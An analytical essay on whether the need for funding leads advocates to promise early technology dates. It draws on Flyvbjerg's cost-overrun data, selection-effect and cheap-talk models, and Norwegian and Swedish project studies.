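# Overpromising to win funding as a cause of missed technology deadlines

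## The claim, its rivals and how to tell them apart

People who need money for a hard technical goal often say that it is near, and then miss the predicted date. In *Surgery*, a Time cover story of May 1965, the Houston heart surgeon Michael DeBakey said that 50 million dollars "today" could bring an artificial heart for permanent implantation within three to five years. Advocates of fusion power, space flight and artificial intelligence have made similar promises. The question is whether the need for money leads people to predict such early dates, or whether they do so for reasons unrelated to funding.

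The claim has five causal steps. A funder will pay for a goal only if it looks near. The advocate knows this and states a near date. The funder pays, but the date passes without the goal being met. The advocate loses little, so the next advocate has good reason to do the same.

Some testimony supports the start of the chain, though it concerns costs more often than dates. Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of very large projects, is the best-known proponent of the view that promoters skew their estimates to get approval. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, quotes a British planner who said that planners often know both that a budget is too low and that a higher figure would hurt their chances of national funding. As for whether optimism wins funding, the Associated Press (2019) recalls that DeBakey and other scientists told Congress in the early 1960s that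 the artificial heart could reach "full fruition if we had more funds", and received 10 million dollars. The money followed the appeal, but that doesn't show that the appeal's optimism won it.

The claim that the penalty is small has better support. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, describes how Sweden revises its twelve-year transport plan every four years. Planners could use the revision to drop projects whose costs have risen, but they usually drop fewer than a handful, and often none. On a much smaller scale, a software engineer writes in *Giving calibrated time estimates can have social costs* that managers seemed to think less of people who gave long, accurate estimates, while colleagues gave shorter estimates and overran them, though this is one person's impression. The causal chain only requires the advocate to expect a small penalty when giving the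 date, because an unforeseen punishment years later cannot have influenced that date.

### Terms

An overpromise is a stated date or result more favourable than the speaker's evidence supports, whether or not the speaker knows it. When Eurotunnel, the private owner of the Channel Tunnel, first sold shares, it told investors that 10 percent was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction came in 80 percent over budget. The statement was an overpromise because of evidence that could have been collected at the time, not because of the overrun itself. Bridges and tunnels in Flyvbjerg's sample ran 33.8 percent over budget on average, and overruns across his whole sample had stayed at the same level for seventy years.

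Strategic misrepresentation is deliberately understating cost or time, or overstating benefit, to win approval or money. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates always came out low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

Optimism bias means that sincere forecasts are too favourable on average. Flyvbjerg's example is Geoffrey Faber, who put his own money, his mother's and some friends' into the publishing house that became Faber & Faber, and was close to bankruptcy within about a year. Faber was probably not trying to deceive investors, since he was risking his own money and his mother's.

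The planning fallacy is the narrower tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take despite knowing that similar tasks ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5 days, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. In a separate classroom survey, students reported that about two thirds of their past projects had finished later than they expected, so ignorance of the pattern does not explain the underestimates.

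The slip ratio is the time actually taken divided by the time promised, both counted from the day of the promise. For the theses it is about 1.6. Planners in 1957 expected to complete the Sydney Opera House early in 1963, but it opened in 1973, which gives a ratio between 2.5 and 3. Work that never finishes has no ratio, so the measure leaves it out. Four of the 37 students still had not handed in a thesis two semesters later, and Buehler and colleagues excluded them from the average, which makes the slip look smaller than it was. Leaving out unfinished work matters far more for technologies, because some never arrive.

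A conditional date is one that the speaker promises to meet only if a funder provides a stated budget. DeBakey's date was conditional, so if nobody supplies the 50 million dollars, he breaks no promise by missing it.

The selection effect makes funded projects run late on average even when no one is biased, because funders pick the projects whose estimates happened to be too short. Suppose ten honest teams would each need ten years, and their guesses scatter from seven to thirteen years, with an average of ten. A funder who backs the three teams with the shortest guesses gets three late projects.

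### Rival explanations of a missed date

The obvious rival explanation is honest error, since forecasters work with thin data and imperfect methods. If this were the only cause, about as many projects would finish early as late, and the misses would shrink as methods improved. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) bases much of its case on the failure of this prediction, since 86 percent of the transport projects in its data overran their budgets.

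That rules out random error, but not sincere optimism, which pushes every estimate the same way. Flyvbjerg answered in 2005 that a profession would have learned from seventy years of overruns if it had wanted to. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo had already disputed this in a 2003 exchange with him in the *Harvard Business Review*, arguing that experts may simply fail to learn from their own or other people's mistakes. Flyvbjerg later discussed this with Kahneman and now says that both causes operate. He expects sincere optimism to dominate where little is at stake, and deliberate distortion where political pressure is high. This is plausible, though he proposes it without claiming to have measured it.

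Selection further weakens the argument from lopsided errors. In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) prove that if a higher forecast makes a project more likely to win approval, approved projects disappoint on average even when forecasts are right on average across all candidates. Let X be a project's true payoff, Y its forecast payoff and E the average. Then E(Y − X) = 0 across all candidates, but E(Y − X | approved) > 0.

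Eliasson and Fosgerau also checked whether the effect is large enough to matter. They took 461 road and rail schemes on a Swedish shortlist, treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added unbiased random errors, and picked the 100 schemes that then looked best. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3 (roughly, a typical miss of 30 percent), the chosen schemes overran by about 15 percent. At 0.5 they overran by about 30 percent. Published studies of real overruns report averages between 0 and 50 percent, so selection alone could produce figures of that size. They say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deception.

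If selection alone explains the bias, the bias should disappear when losing applications are counted too. This is nearly impossible to check for roads, because nobody builds the rejected ones. It is easier for technologies, because an unfunded team's prediction of a working device by 1990 can still be checked if others have since built the device. Stiffer competition for funds should increase both selection bias and the temptation to promise an earlier date, so finding more bias where competition is stiffer would not show which explanation is right.

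Another explanation for some missed deadlines is that the promised money never arrived. If so, programs that received the full sum on schedule should finish near their dates, and underfunded ones should not. The Canadian transcontinental railway seems to fit this partly. British Columbia joined Canada in 1871 on condition that the line reach the coast by 1881, but workers drove the last spike in 1885, after what Buehler and colleagues describe as an economic depression and political changes. However, advocates can cause a shortage themselves by understating the cost, because the budget they requested can arrive in full and still run out.

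Another possible cause is that the goal changed. Eliasson found that the estimated costs of Swedish projects rose by 28 percent on average between early and late planning, but by only about 7 percent between the go-ahead and completion, and he notes that planners commonly alter scope and design along the way. If a changed goal explains a missed deadline, the delay should start when the goal changed, and the original version should have been achievable near the original date. Flyvbjerg and colleagues object that scope changes are a cause but not the root cause, because planners know from experience that projects grow and still leave the growth out of their estimates. That seems fair for railways, since planners have many to learn from, but less fair for a device that nobody has built. Goals can also shrink. The Sydney Opera House was scaled down before it opened, and DeBakey's offer was for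 an artificial heart "or the vital parts of one", which left some room to declare success without a complete heart.

Another possible explanation is that the work was harder than anyone could have known. In that case the date was not an overpromise, because it matched the evidence available at the time. If this is right, experts with nothing to gain should have given similar dates at the time, and the delay should have come from obstacles that nobody listed at the start. DeBakey did say that the available materials damaged the blood and might stiffen with long use. If those problems caused the delay, his defenders can hardly claim that they were unforeseen.

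### Three tests

If the need for money drives the date, then the same person should give an earlier date to a funder than in private. An internal schedule or a letter to a colleague that puts the goal years later than the grant application does would be about the best evidence possible, because the speaker's knowledge and temperament are the same in both. But people may also give early dates to look competent, even when no money is at stake. *The social implications of planning* (Pezzo, 2006) proposes that concern with appearances contributes to the planning fallacy, and does so more strongly after a missed deadline. So if money is the cause, the date given to a funder should also be earlier than the date given to an audience with no money to offer.

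Advocates may also come to believe their own pitch. The economists Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker theorize that people weigh the pleasure of hopeful beliefs against the harm of acting on them. Their theory implies that rewards for fast completion make the beliefs themselves more optimistic. An advocate who believed the pitch would give the same early date in private. Matching public and private dates are therefore evidence against strategic misrepresentation, but the prospect of money may still have led to the early date by making the advocate sincerely more optimistic.

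People who need the money should also give earlier dates than equally informed people who do not. Equally informed people are hard to find for this comparison. Buehler and colleagues found that students underestimated their own completion times while observers overestimated other people's, although no grant depended on either estimate. A project's leader would therefore give an earlier date than an outside critic even without a funding motive. A fairer comparison is with someone who does the same work but has secure funding. A rival who wants the same budget for a different machine is unsuitable, because that person gains from predicting a late date for the project.

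Finally, if the funding account is right, promised dates should move later once there is a penalty for missing them. Eliasson reviews Norwegian research in which outside checks on initial estimates sharply reduced cost overruns, and a British study in which reference class forecasting (estimating from the outcomes of similar past projects) also reduced them. Both results fit the funding account, but they fit sincere optimism equally well, because an outside check corrects an honest underestimate as readily as a deliberate one.

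An actual penalty is more informative. Flyvbjerg and colleagues mention lawsuits in Australia and the United States against transport forecasters over misleading forecasts. If the same firms made more cautious forecasts straight afterwards, with no new data or methods, that would suggest they had known better before. It wouldn't prove it, because an honest forecaster who faces a fine for lateness and no reward for finishing early will also add a safety margin. Later dates under a penalty show that forecasters respond to incentives, but showing that the old dates were too early requires comparing them with when the projects were actually finished.

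### Early dates and late technology

Writers on missed deadlines often run two questions together: whether the incentive made the date early, and whether it made the technology late. A slip ratio mixes them. Suppose an advocate promises a result in five years, an informed person with no stake would have said ten on the same day, and the work takes twenty. The slip ratio is 4, and it splits into two factors:

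time taken / time promised = (disinterested estimate / time promised) × (time taken / disinterested estimate)

Suppose an advocate expects a project to take ten years but promises it in five, and it takes twenty. The project has taken four times as long as promised, because the promise was half the advocate's estimate and the work took twice that estimate. The need for money may explain why the advocate promised five years, but it does not by itself explain why the work took twice as long as the advocate expected.

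An overpromise can also add to that second factor. Flyvbjerg points out that a project that overruns its budget has to wait while its backers find more money, and may have to win approval again. After the first overruns in Sydney, the Parliament of New South Wales insisted on approving every further 10 percent increase, and each one started a new political fight. Eliasson adds that when a funder commits based on an early estimate, planners have less reason to look for a cheaper design, and the funder may have picked the wrong project.

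Overpromising could also speed up a technology's arrival. An early date may win funding that a realistic one would not, in which case the technology arrives later than its advocates said but sooner than it otherwise would. A tight deadline may also make people work faster. Students in Buehler's classroom survey said they finished about three quarters of their projects on the day of the deadline. Judging which effect was larger in a given case requires a comparable program whose backers promised less.

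## Why a contest for funds rewards early dates

A team that wants money usually knows more about its own schedule than the funder does, and it usually has rivals. Economists have modelled both situations, though mostly for company managers, job applicants and road builders. In some of these models people slightly distort the truth, but in one of them everyone is honest.

### Talk that costs nothing

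Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing to make and that the listener cannot check when deciding. A promised date is often cheap talk because nobody can check it until years after the grant. Crawford and Sobel (1982) found in *Strategic Information Transmission* that when the speaker's interests differ somewhat from the listener's, the speaker in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies.

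Suppose a technology will arrive within 30 years, and the funder considers every date in that period equally likely. The advocate knows the true date. The funder wants to believe the true date, to spend the right amount, while the advocate wants the funder to believe a date three years too early. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the date the funder believes and the date they want the funder to believe. A date that is far too early therefore hurts the advocate as well. Someone who convinces a funder that a 25-year project needs only five years may get money for a factory when the project still needs a laboratory.

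Exact dates cannot be credible here. If the funder believed them, an advocate with a 20-year project would say 17 years. A funder who knew this would add three years, so the advocate would say 14, and so on. A vague statement can be credible, because replacing it with the other available statement would shift the funder's belief further than the advocate wants.

Say the advocate has two statements, "within x years" and "later". A funder who hears "within x years" expects the midpoint of that range, x/2, and one who hears "later" expects (x + 30)/2. An advocate whose true date is exactly x must be indifferent between the statements, or else advocates just to one side of x would switch. That advocate wants the funder to believe x − 3, and is indifferent when x − 3 lies halfway between the funder's two possible beliefs:

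x − 3 = ½ [x/2 + (x + 30)/2]

The right-hand side is x/2 + 7.5, so x = 21. The funder expects the project to take 10.5 years if the advocate says "within 21 years" and 25.5 years if the advocate says "later". An advocate with a 21-year project would like the funder to expect 18 years, which is 7.5 years from both estimates. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works through the same case on a scale from 0 to 1, with a speaker who exaggerates upwards by 0.1. Its dividing point is 0.3, which corresponds to 21 years on a 30-year scale that runs in the opposite direction.

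A third statement does not fit because the same indifference condition makes each range 12 years longer (four times the bias) than the next later one, so three ranges would need more than 0 + 12 + 24 = 36 years. With a bias of only one year, four statements would fit. As the bias grows, the "later" range shrinks, and it vanishes when the bias reaches 7.5 years. At that level or above, the funder learns nothing from the advocate and still expects 15 years.

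The limit of two statements depends on the details of the model. Blume and colleagues show that a small chance of the message getting garbled can make a third statement credible, but in their example the funder's typical error falls only from about 5.3 years to 5.2 on the 30-year scale.

The funder learns more from "later", which hurts the advocate's case, than from the more hopeful "within 21 years". The funder's remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2.6 years after "later" and about 6 years after "within 21 years".

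A bias of three years probably understates the bias of many advocates, who would like more money however far off the goal is. In *Signaling Games*, a review of the field, Sobel (2007) notes that if every speaker wants the listener to do the same thing, cheap talk conveys nothing. For example, every job applicant would claim to be excellent, so employers would ignore the claim and offer everyone the same wage.

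Sobel also reviews conditions under which talk can still be informative. An advocate with two projects may be able to say credibly which will finish first, even if funders wouldn't believe a date for either. Proof helps more, because a team that is ahead of the others has reason to demonstrate its progress if it can. The next best team then has reason to do the same, and so on, so funders should take silence as bad news.

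None of this explains why promised dates are mostly too early. In the model, words get their meaning from how advocates use them. If everyone with a project that needs less than 21 years says "ten years", funders learn that the phrase means "less than 21 years", and about half of those projects finish within ten years. Cheap talk explains why dates carry little information, but explaining why they are early on average requires another assumption, such as listeners who take the words literally. Blume and colleagues mention later work with credulous listeners in which claims do inflate.

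### Inflation that everyone expects

Applicants may inflate their claims even when funders are not gullible, provided that inflating has a real downside. The economist Jeremy Stein showed this for company profits in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989). In his model, managers can raise this year's profits by quietly giving up good investments, which lowers next year's profits by more. Investors cannot see them do it, but they know managers are tempted and correctly subtract the expected inflation when they value the company. Managers still inflate profits, a behavior economists call signal-jamming.

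The condition that fixes the amount of inflation, b, is

c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα/r]

Here c′(b) is what the last dollar of extra profit this year costs the company next year, and r is the interest rate. The manager sells a share π of his stock at today's price, and α is the weight investors give to current profits when they predict future ones. If the manager sells no stock, π = 0, so c′(b) = 1 + r and he does not inflate current profits. With r at 10 percent, π at 0.2 and α at 0.5, he will give up as much as $2.75 next year for one more dollar now.

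The same logic applies to dates if a laboratory has to do more than state an early date. To appear five years further along than it is, it may have to rush a demonstration, skip tests or take people off the hardest problem. Suppose each year it takes off the date brings in an extra $1 million, and each additional year costs more to fake, reaching $1 million for the fifth. The laboratory will then take five years off. It will promise to finish a 12-year project in 7 years, and the funder will add 5 years and expect it to take 12.

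If the laboratory instead says 12, the funder still adds 5 and believes 17. Honesty saves the laboratory the roughly $2.5 million that faking would have cost, but loses it $5 million in funding. So it keeps overpromising, and so does every other laboratory, although all of them would be better off if they could agree to stop. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Because the funder corrects for the overpromising and arrives at the right date anyway, the rushed demonstrations are wasted.

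This argument may not fit hard technologies well. Managers inflate current results less when investors give those results little weight, which Stein expects with start-ups whose product does not exist yet. Funders may likewise learn little from a demonstration today about when a fusion plant will work. If so, a sensible funder gives the demonstration little weight, and a laboratory gains little by rushing it. The pressure should be greater for a program with regular milestones that funders treat as informative.

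Stein admits that his theory is hard to test, because outsiders cannot see the sacrifices that matter. He offers one suggestive case, that of Analog Devices, a semiconductor company that invested in small technology firms through a subsidiary. At first, Analog's own profits did not include these firms' losses, but in 1985 a new accounting standard forced it to include them. Its investments in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then recovered to $6.1 million in 1987. However, Analog kept increasing its spending on in-house research, which also reduced its profits.

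In his theory, π is lower for companies with enough cash because they don't need to impress investors. A laboratory with secure funding should therefore give later dates than an equally good one that must raise money next year.

### The shortest of five honest estimates

The selection effect needs no inflation, and its size is easy to work out. Suppose five projects each truly need 10 years. Each team makes an honest estimate, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 years, and the funder backs the team with the shortest. On average the lowest of five draws from a normal distribution lies 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected promise is

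10 − 1.16 × 3 ≈ 6.5 years

The winner then runs 3.5 years late on average, even though no one lied. It finishes late unless all five teams overestimate the time they need, so it would be late in 31 cases out of 32.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in the study of business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In one of their examples, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are equally good, and the one that looks best disappoints by 0.85 standard deviations. In a three-team contest, that would make the winner about 2.5 years late. Seven winners in eight would be late, which is close to the 86 percent of transport projects that overran their budgets in Flyvbjerg's data.

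The disappointment is largest when the projects are equal. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, recalculated it for options that differ and confirmed that it shrinks as the gaps between them grow. If the five true durations also vary, with a standard deviation of 3 years, the winner on average promises about 5 years and takes about 7.5. It is still 2.5 years late, but it is faster than the average project, so the funder did well to run the contest.

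Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) prove in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, the working-paper version of their Swedish study, that such contests pick better projects on average than chance would. They add that a funder who responds to disappointments by requiring more favorable forecasts for approval makes them worse, because a project then needs a larger error in its favor to pass. In their simulations with a typical forecasting error of 40 percent and one project in ten approved, costs were almost 40 percent above the estimates.

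This effect should be larger for new technologies than for roads, because nobody has built them before and estimates vary more. Quirk and Terasawa (1984), in *The Winner's Curse and Cost Estimation Bias in Pioneer Projects*, show that under certain conditions the apparent bias grows with uncertainty about the project, even if the estimators' methods are unbiased. In the five-team contest, cutting the standard deviation from 3 years to 1 reduces the expected delay from 3.5 years to 1.2. They also argue that even the most accurate way of estimating, adding up the cost of every part, gives totals that are too low.

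A group of competitors can be too pessimistic on average and still produce winners who are too optimistic. Thaler (1988) describes auctions of jars of coins worth $8.00. The average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

Selection can also start before any funder is involved. Quiggin (1992), in *The Pioneer's Curse*, argues that the people who settle new farmland are those with the highest hopes for it, which is why they overuse it. Similarly, the people who devote a career to an unproven machine are probably those who think it can work soon. In that case the whole pool of applicants would be too hopeful, and including the losing applicants in the count would not remove the bias.

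Choosing the earliest of several honest estimates also gives teams a reason to be dishonest. A team that knew its project needed exactly 10 years, and said so, would win only if all four rivals guessed longer. Its chance of winning would be one in 16, compared with one in five for a team that guesses like the rest. The table shows what happens when teams subtract 3 years from their estimates.

| What the team does | What its four rivals do | Its chance of winning |
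|---|---|---|
| Gives its honest estimate | Give honest estimates | 20% |
| Takes off 3 years | Give honest estimates | 49% |
| Gives its honest estimate | Take off 3 years | 5% |
| Takes off 3 years | Take off 3 years | 20% |

A team improves its chances of winning by taking 3 years off its estimate, whatever its rivals do. When every team does this, nobody's chances improve, and the expected winning promise drops to 3.5 years for work that takes 10. A funder who recognizes this and adds 3 years to every bid estimates the true date better but still picks the same team. Eliasson and Fosgerau similarly point out that adding a standard percentage to every cost estimate, as some governments now do, helps with the overall budget but leaves the ranking of projects unchanged.

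### How late programs survive

All this assumes that the winner loses little by being late. One reason the loss is small is that a funder who has already spent a lot often does best to continue. Suppose an advocate promises a machine worth $1 billion in 7 years, at $100 million a year. It will actually take 12 years and cost $1.2 billion, so a funder who had known this would have refused. After 7 years, though, finishing the machine costs only another $500 million, so continuing is worthwhile even for a funder who rightly ignores the money already spent.

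The calculation gives the same result at every later review where the machine is still 5 years away. A program can therefore stay 5 years from completion indefinitely, while each decision to continue looks sensible on the evidence available at the time. The funder can only break this pattern by doubting the latest 5-year estimate because the earlier ones were wrong.

Some promoters count on this. The forum post *Megaproject management* quotes Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, as saying that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment". He advised digging a hole so big that the city would have to find the money to fill it. Funders may also carry on when they should stop, because they hate to write off what they have spent. *Appendix C Actors and Processes*, a Cambridge University Press text on cost overruns, adds that each choice on the way to a decision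 closes off others, until the people involved find it hard to revise an estimate or abandon the plan.

Contractors strengthen the effect. After a few years, often only one company knows how to build the machine, so the funder cannot easily threaten to go elsewhere. Quirk and Terasawa (1986), in *Sample selection and cost underestimation bias in pioneer projects*, note that economists usually blame overruns in American defence on work given to a single supplier without competition, often under "cost plus a fixed fee" contracts. Under these contracts, the government pays whatever the work costs and the supplier's fee stays the same, so the supplier loses little by being late. A contractor with many employees can also ask politicians to defend the program. Politicians rescued the American artificial heart program in this way in 1988.

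These contracts cannot be the whole explanation, however. A private company cannot bill the government for overruns on its own plant, yet Quirk and Terasawa found that overruns on private first-of-a-kind projects are almost as large and as common as those in defence.

### When lateness costs more than an early date gains

The incentive can reverse. Suppose an advocate gains an amount g for each year by which the promise is earlier, and later pays p for each year by which the work is late. Promising one year less gains g for certain, and costs p multiplied by the chance of finishing late. The best promise is the one at which these balance:

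probability of finishing late = g / p

Suppose a project will take 10 years on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If each year of lateness hurts the advocate twice as much as promising a year earlier helps, the advocate's best promise is 10 years, the honest estimate. If lateness hurts four times as much, the best promise is 12 years. If it hurts only a tenth more, the best promise is 6 years, and if it hurts less than the earlier promise helps, the advocate does best to promise the earliest date the funder will accept.

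The advocate therefore switches from an early date to a late one when the penalty exceeds twice the gain, a threshold that is hard to reach for distant goals. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a penalty due in ten years is worth about 61 percent of its face value today. If the advocate also has only an even chance of still being in the job by then, it is worth about 31 percent. The nominal penalty would then have to be about six and a half times the gain before the advocate had reason to give an honest date.

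Weak penalties for overpromising may do little to prevent it. In the model in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003), a speaker can communicate in two ways, and false statements are penalized in only one of them. As that penalty becomes small, the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty.

People are usually cautious when the penalty for missing a forecast is heavy and comes soon. A sales manager whose bonus depends on beating a forecast has good reason to forecast low, and a builder who pays for each day of delay will add some weeks to the schedule. The builder also has reason to allow for the winner's curse, since winning the contract suggests the bid was too low. But people often fail to allow for it. Thaler's winning bidders lost $2.01 on average, even though they bore the loss themselves.

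Some teams may also gain by not promising an early date. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) presents a model in which managers whose company has had a temporary setback cut investment to raise profits and show investors that the company is sound. Managers of the strongest companies don't make these cuts, because investors have other evidence of their strength. A laboratory with a working prototype may likewise be able to risk a cautious date when a weaker rival cannot.

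### Telling the models apart

Including the losing proposals, which tests for selection, can also distinguish between the other two models. Suppose a researcher had every proposal from one contest for a technology that somebody eventually built. If advocates were only engaging in cheap talk, teams whose approach proved quick would have promised nearly the same dates as teams whose approach proved slow. If they were all inflating their promises as Stein's managers do, quick teams would still have promised earlier dates than slow ones, but winners and losers would have been too early by a similar amount.

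If selection were the only cause, the errors would cancel out across all the teams. In the five-team example, the winner promises 6.5 years and the four losers promise 10.9 on average, so the losers' dates would be slightly too late. With the file, one could also separate the causes when they occur together. If every team takes 3 years off its estimate, the winner runs 6.5 years late. The average error over all five teams is 3 years, which comes from the inflation, and the other 3.5 years of the winner's delay come from picking the shortest bid.

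Files like this are rare, but Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest a test that needs only finished projects. Under selection, the projects that turn out worst should also have missed their forecasts by the most, whereas if every forecast were inflated equally, every project would miss by the same amount. However, honest forecasters who know little tend to predict close to the typical duration, so the slowest projects miss by the most even without selection.

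Neither test can distinguish deliberate inflation from sincere optimism, since both make the losing teams' dates too early. That would require the teams' internal schedules, or the dates for which they hired staff and ordered parts.

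## Forecast errors across large sets of projects

Records of losing bids are rare, so most researchers have compared forecasts with results for completed projects. Most of their data cover the costs of roads and railways, not the dates of inventions, so we can learn little from them about how late a new technology will be. The data can still show whether cost forecasts tend to be too low, as we would expect if forecasters needed to win funding.

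### Error or lie

The best-known data come from *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002), which covers 258 transport projects worth $90 billion, completed in 20 countries between 1927 and 1998. It compares each project's final construction cost, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. Of these projects, 86 percent ran over budget. The average overrun was 28 percent, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. Railways overran by 45 percent on average, bridges and tunnels by 34 percent, and roads by 20 percent.

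Flyvbjerg and colleagues then argue by elimination. If the errors were honest mistakes, about half of the 258 projects (129, give or take 8) should have gone over budget, but about 222 did. The errors should also have shrunk as forecasters gained experience, but they showed no significant trend by year of decision, which was known for 111 projects (p = 0.22), or by year of completion, which was known for 246 (p = 0.28).

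They also reject sincere optimism as the main cause, because they would expect a profession to unlearn it within seventy years. They think forecasters learned instead that a low estimate gets a project built and has few consequences for the forecaster afterwards. They conclude that lying best explains the pattern, but do not claim final proof, which would require asking many forecasters about their intentions.

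Honest errors need not scatter evenly, because a tunnel can cost three times its estimate but its cost cannot fall below zero. A planner who honestly reports the single most likely cost will therefore overrun more often than not. This skew cannot explain the whole pattern. If costs follow a lognormal curve (a standard lopsided distribution) and vary about as much as they did in this sample, about 62 percent of projects would go over budget, well below the 86 percent observed.

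The lack of a trend is also weak evidence that nobody learned, because the tests could have missed a large improvement. If the 111 decisions were spread evenly over seventy years, the test had only an even chance of detecting a fall of about 25 percentage points in the average overrun, which would have eliminated nearly all of it. For the 246 completion years, the figure is about 17 points. Both tests were even weaker if the projects were concentrated in recent decades.

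Planners may also have had little chance to learn from their errors. In *Early Underestimation of Costs*, Welde (2014) followed twelve large Norwegian projects from the first proposal onwards. On average, approval came eleven and a half years after that proposal, and construction took about seven more. Whoever made the first estimate would have waited some 18 years to find out how wrong it was, and might have retired or changed jobs by then.

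Even proof that an estimate was deliberately low would not show that it was meant to win funding. Some forecasters told Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, that they kept estimates low to save public money, because they believed contractors spend whatever the budget allows. Flyvbjerg and colleagues count this as lying too, and object that it leads governments to build the wrong projects.

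A better test of that account is whether bias is larger where projects compete for money, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculate. American states receive most of their federal highway money by formula, so they gain little from a low estimate. Urban rail projects compete for federal grants, and large rail lines, bridges and tunnels more often need voter approval. Roads overran by less than half as much as railways. American roads overran by 8.4 percent on average, against 22.4 percent in Europe, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.184).

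The need for money would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because railways and tunnels are harder to build than roads. Comparing similar roads, some funded by formula and some by competition, would separate the two explanations, but the study lacked the data to do this.

### The dispute over the 2002 study

In 2018 Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two construction researchers in Australia, attacked the study in an article with "fake news" in its title. Forster (2018), in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, quotes their case at length. They accept that overruns are common and that deception sometimes plays a part, but say most overruns come from changes in a project's scope and definition. They object that the study uses an unrepresentative sample, measures overruns from too early an estimate, and never examines the forecasters' motives. They also say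 that "error or lie" leaves out other explanations.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied the same year that they had already admitted the problem with the sample in 2002. They had used all the projects with reliable figures, 258 of the 343 they found. They expect this sample to understate overruns, because managers of the worst projects have reason to withhold their accounts. One check supports them. Managers had less chance to choose the figures for a set of Swedish roads, which came from the national auditor, and those roads showed larger overruns than the others. By 2016 Flyvbjerg had data on 2,062 projects and reported the same pattern.

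Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer to measure overruns from the budget at the signing of the contract, which usually makes the overruns smaller. This is a sensible way to judge a builder, but the wrong way to find out whether a low forecast helped to win approval, because the contract is signed after approval.

They also cite an Australian analysis of 836 projects, in which only 34 percent went over budget. The reply shows that this figure is doubtful. The analysts had no early costs for 68 percent of their projects and assumed that none of these had overrun early on. They also removed 56 projects with very large overruns from a database of 542. In a set of 51 projects whose figures they had gathered themselves, 65 percent overran. In one of Love's own earlier studies, 55 of 58 Australian projects exceeded even their contract budgets.

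The evidence therefore favors Flyvbjerg and colleagues on how common overruns are, but their claims about intent are weaker. In 2002 they rejected sincere optimism as a primary cause, while in 2018 they wrote that "delusion and deception are complementary" and blamed both psychological and political bias. They say that their data fit both kinds of theory at p < 0.001, but that result only rules out errors that scatter evenly and cannot show how much of the bias is sincere. Their evidence for deception comes from interviews with planners.

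The reply also repeats the claim that honest errors would be roughly random. It does not cite Eliasson and Fosgerau, who had proved five years earlier that choosing among honest forecasts makes the chosen projects disappoint. Selection may also start before projects reach a list of candidates. Eliasson and Fosgerau note that a traffic forecast for a very large project can cost several hundred thousand euros, so officials commission one only if the project already looks promising. Even a complete set of formal bids would therefore omit ideas dropped after a rough calculation.

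The 2002 data pose a problem for the selection argument, because selection bias shrinks as forecasts improve, so better forecasting should have reduced overruns. If overruns really did stay level for seventy years, either forecasts became no more accurate or competition among projects increased. The trend tests are weak, so overruns may also have fallen undetected.

### Estimates that rise before approval

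Promoters make their first promises long before a parliament approves a project, and by then the project has usually passed several earlier rounds of selection. *Cost escalations in the front-end of projects* (2017) reports substantial cost increases on Norwegian roads before approval and small overruns after it. Welde, Odeck and Saxebol put the average increase before approval at 30 to 50 percent and the average overrun afterwards at close to zero.

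*Cost Escalation before the Formal Decision to Build* (Welde, 2018) covers 38 road and rail projects that appeared in two successive national transport plans. Their estimated costs rose by an average of 49 percent from one plan to the next. The government expressed concern, but planning continued as before.

The increases were far larger in the twelve projects that Welde studied in 2014. The table shows six of them.

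| Project | Change in estimate before approval | Change in cost after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Holmenkollen ski arena | +1,291% | +186% |
| St. Olav's Hospital | +383% | +129% |
| Oslo opera house | +224% | +17% |
| Skjold missile boats | +145% | −8% |
| Sandvika–Asker railway | +137% | −19% |
| Hardanger Bridge | +70% | +8% |

The missile boats and the railway would count as successes if measured only from approval, but the boats cost more than twice their first estimate and the railway nearly twice. These figures are not representative of Norwegian projects in general. Andersen, Samset and Welde (2016) say in *Low estimates* that their study of early underestimation used a small sample with exceptional cost increases, and Welde's twelve cases also include extreme ones.

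The ski arena looks most like an overpromise. The first estimate, which works out at about 48 million kroner, came from a skiing association that wanted the arena, and the city was likely to agree to that price. The approved figure was about 660 million, and the final cost was about 1.9 billion. But Welde also points to time pressure, poor skills and a plan that changed from an upgrade to a complete rebuild.

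Welde sorted the causes in all twelve projects. He found underestimated risks in nine, overestimated benefits in eight and inadequate methods in five. For strategic reasons, promoters had split the project into parts in four cases, enlarged it in four, and underestimated its cost in only one, the hospital. These counts seem to favor honest error as the explanation, but Welde classed underestimated risk as a mistake in thinking, although he wrote in his 2018 list of causes that planners underestimate risks "unknowingly or deliberately".

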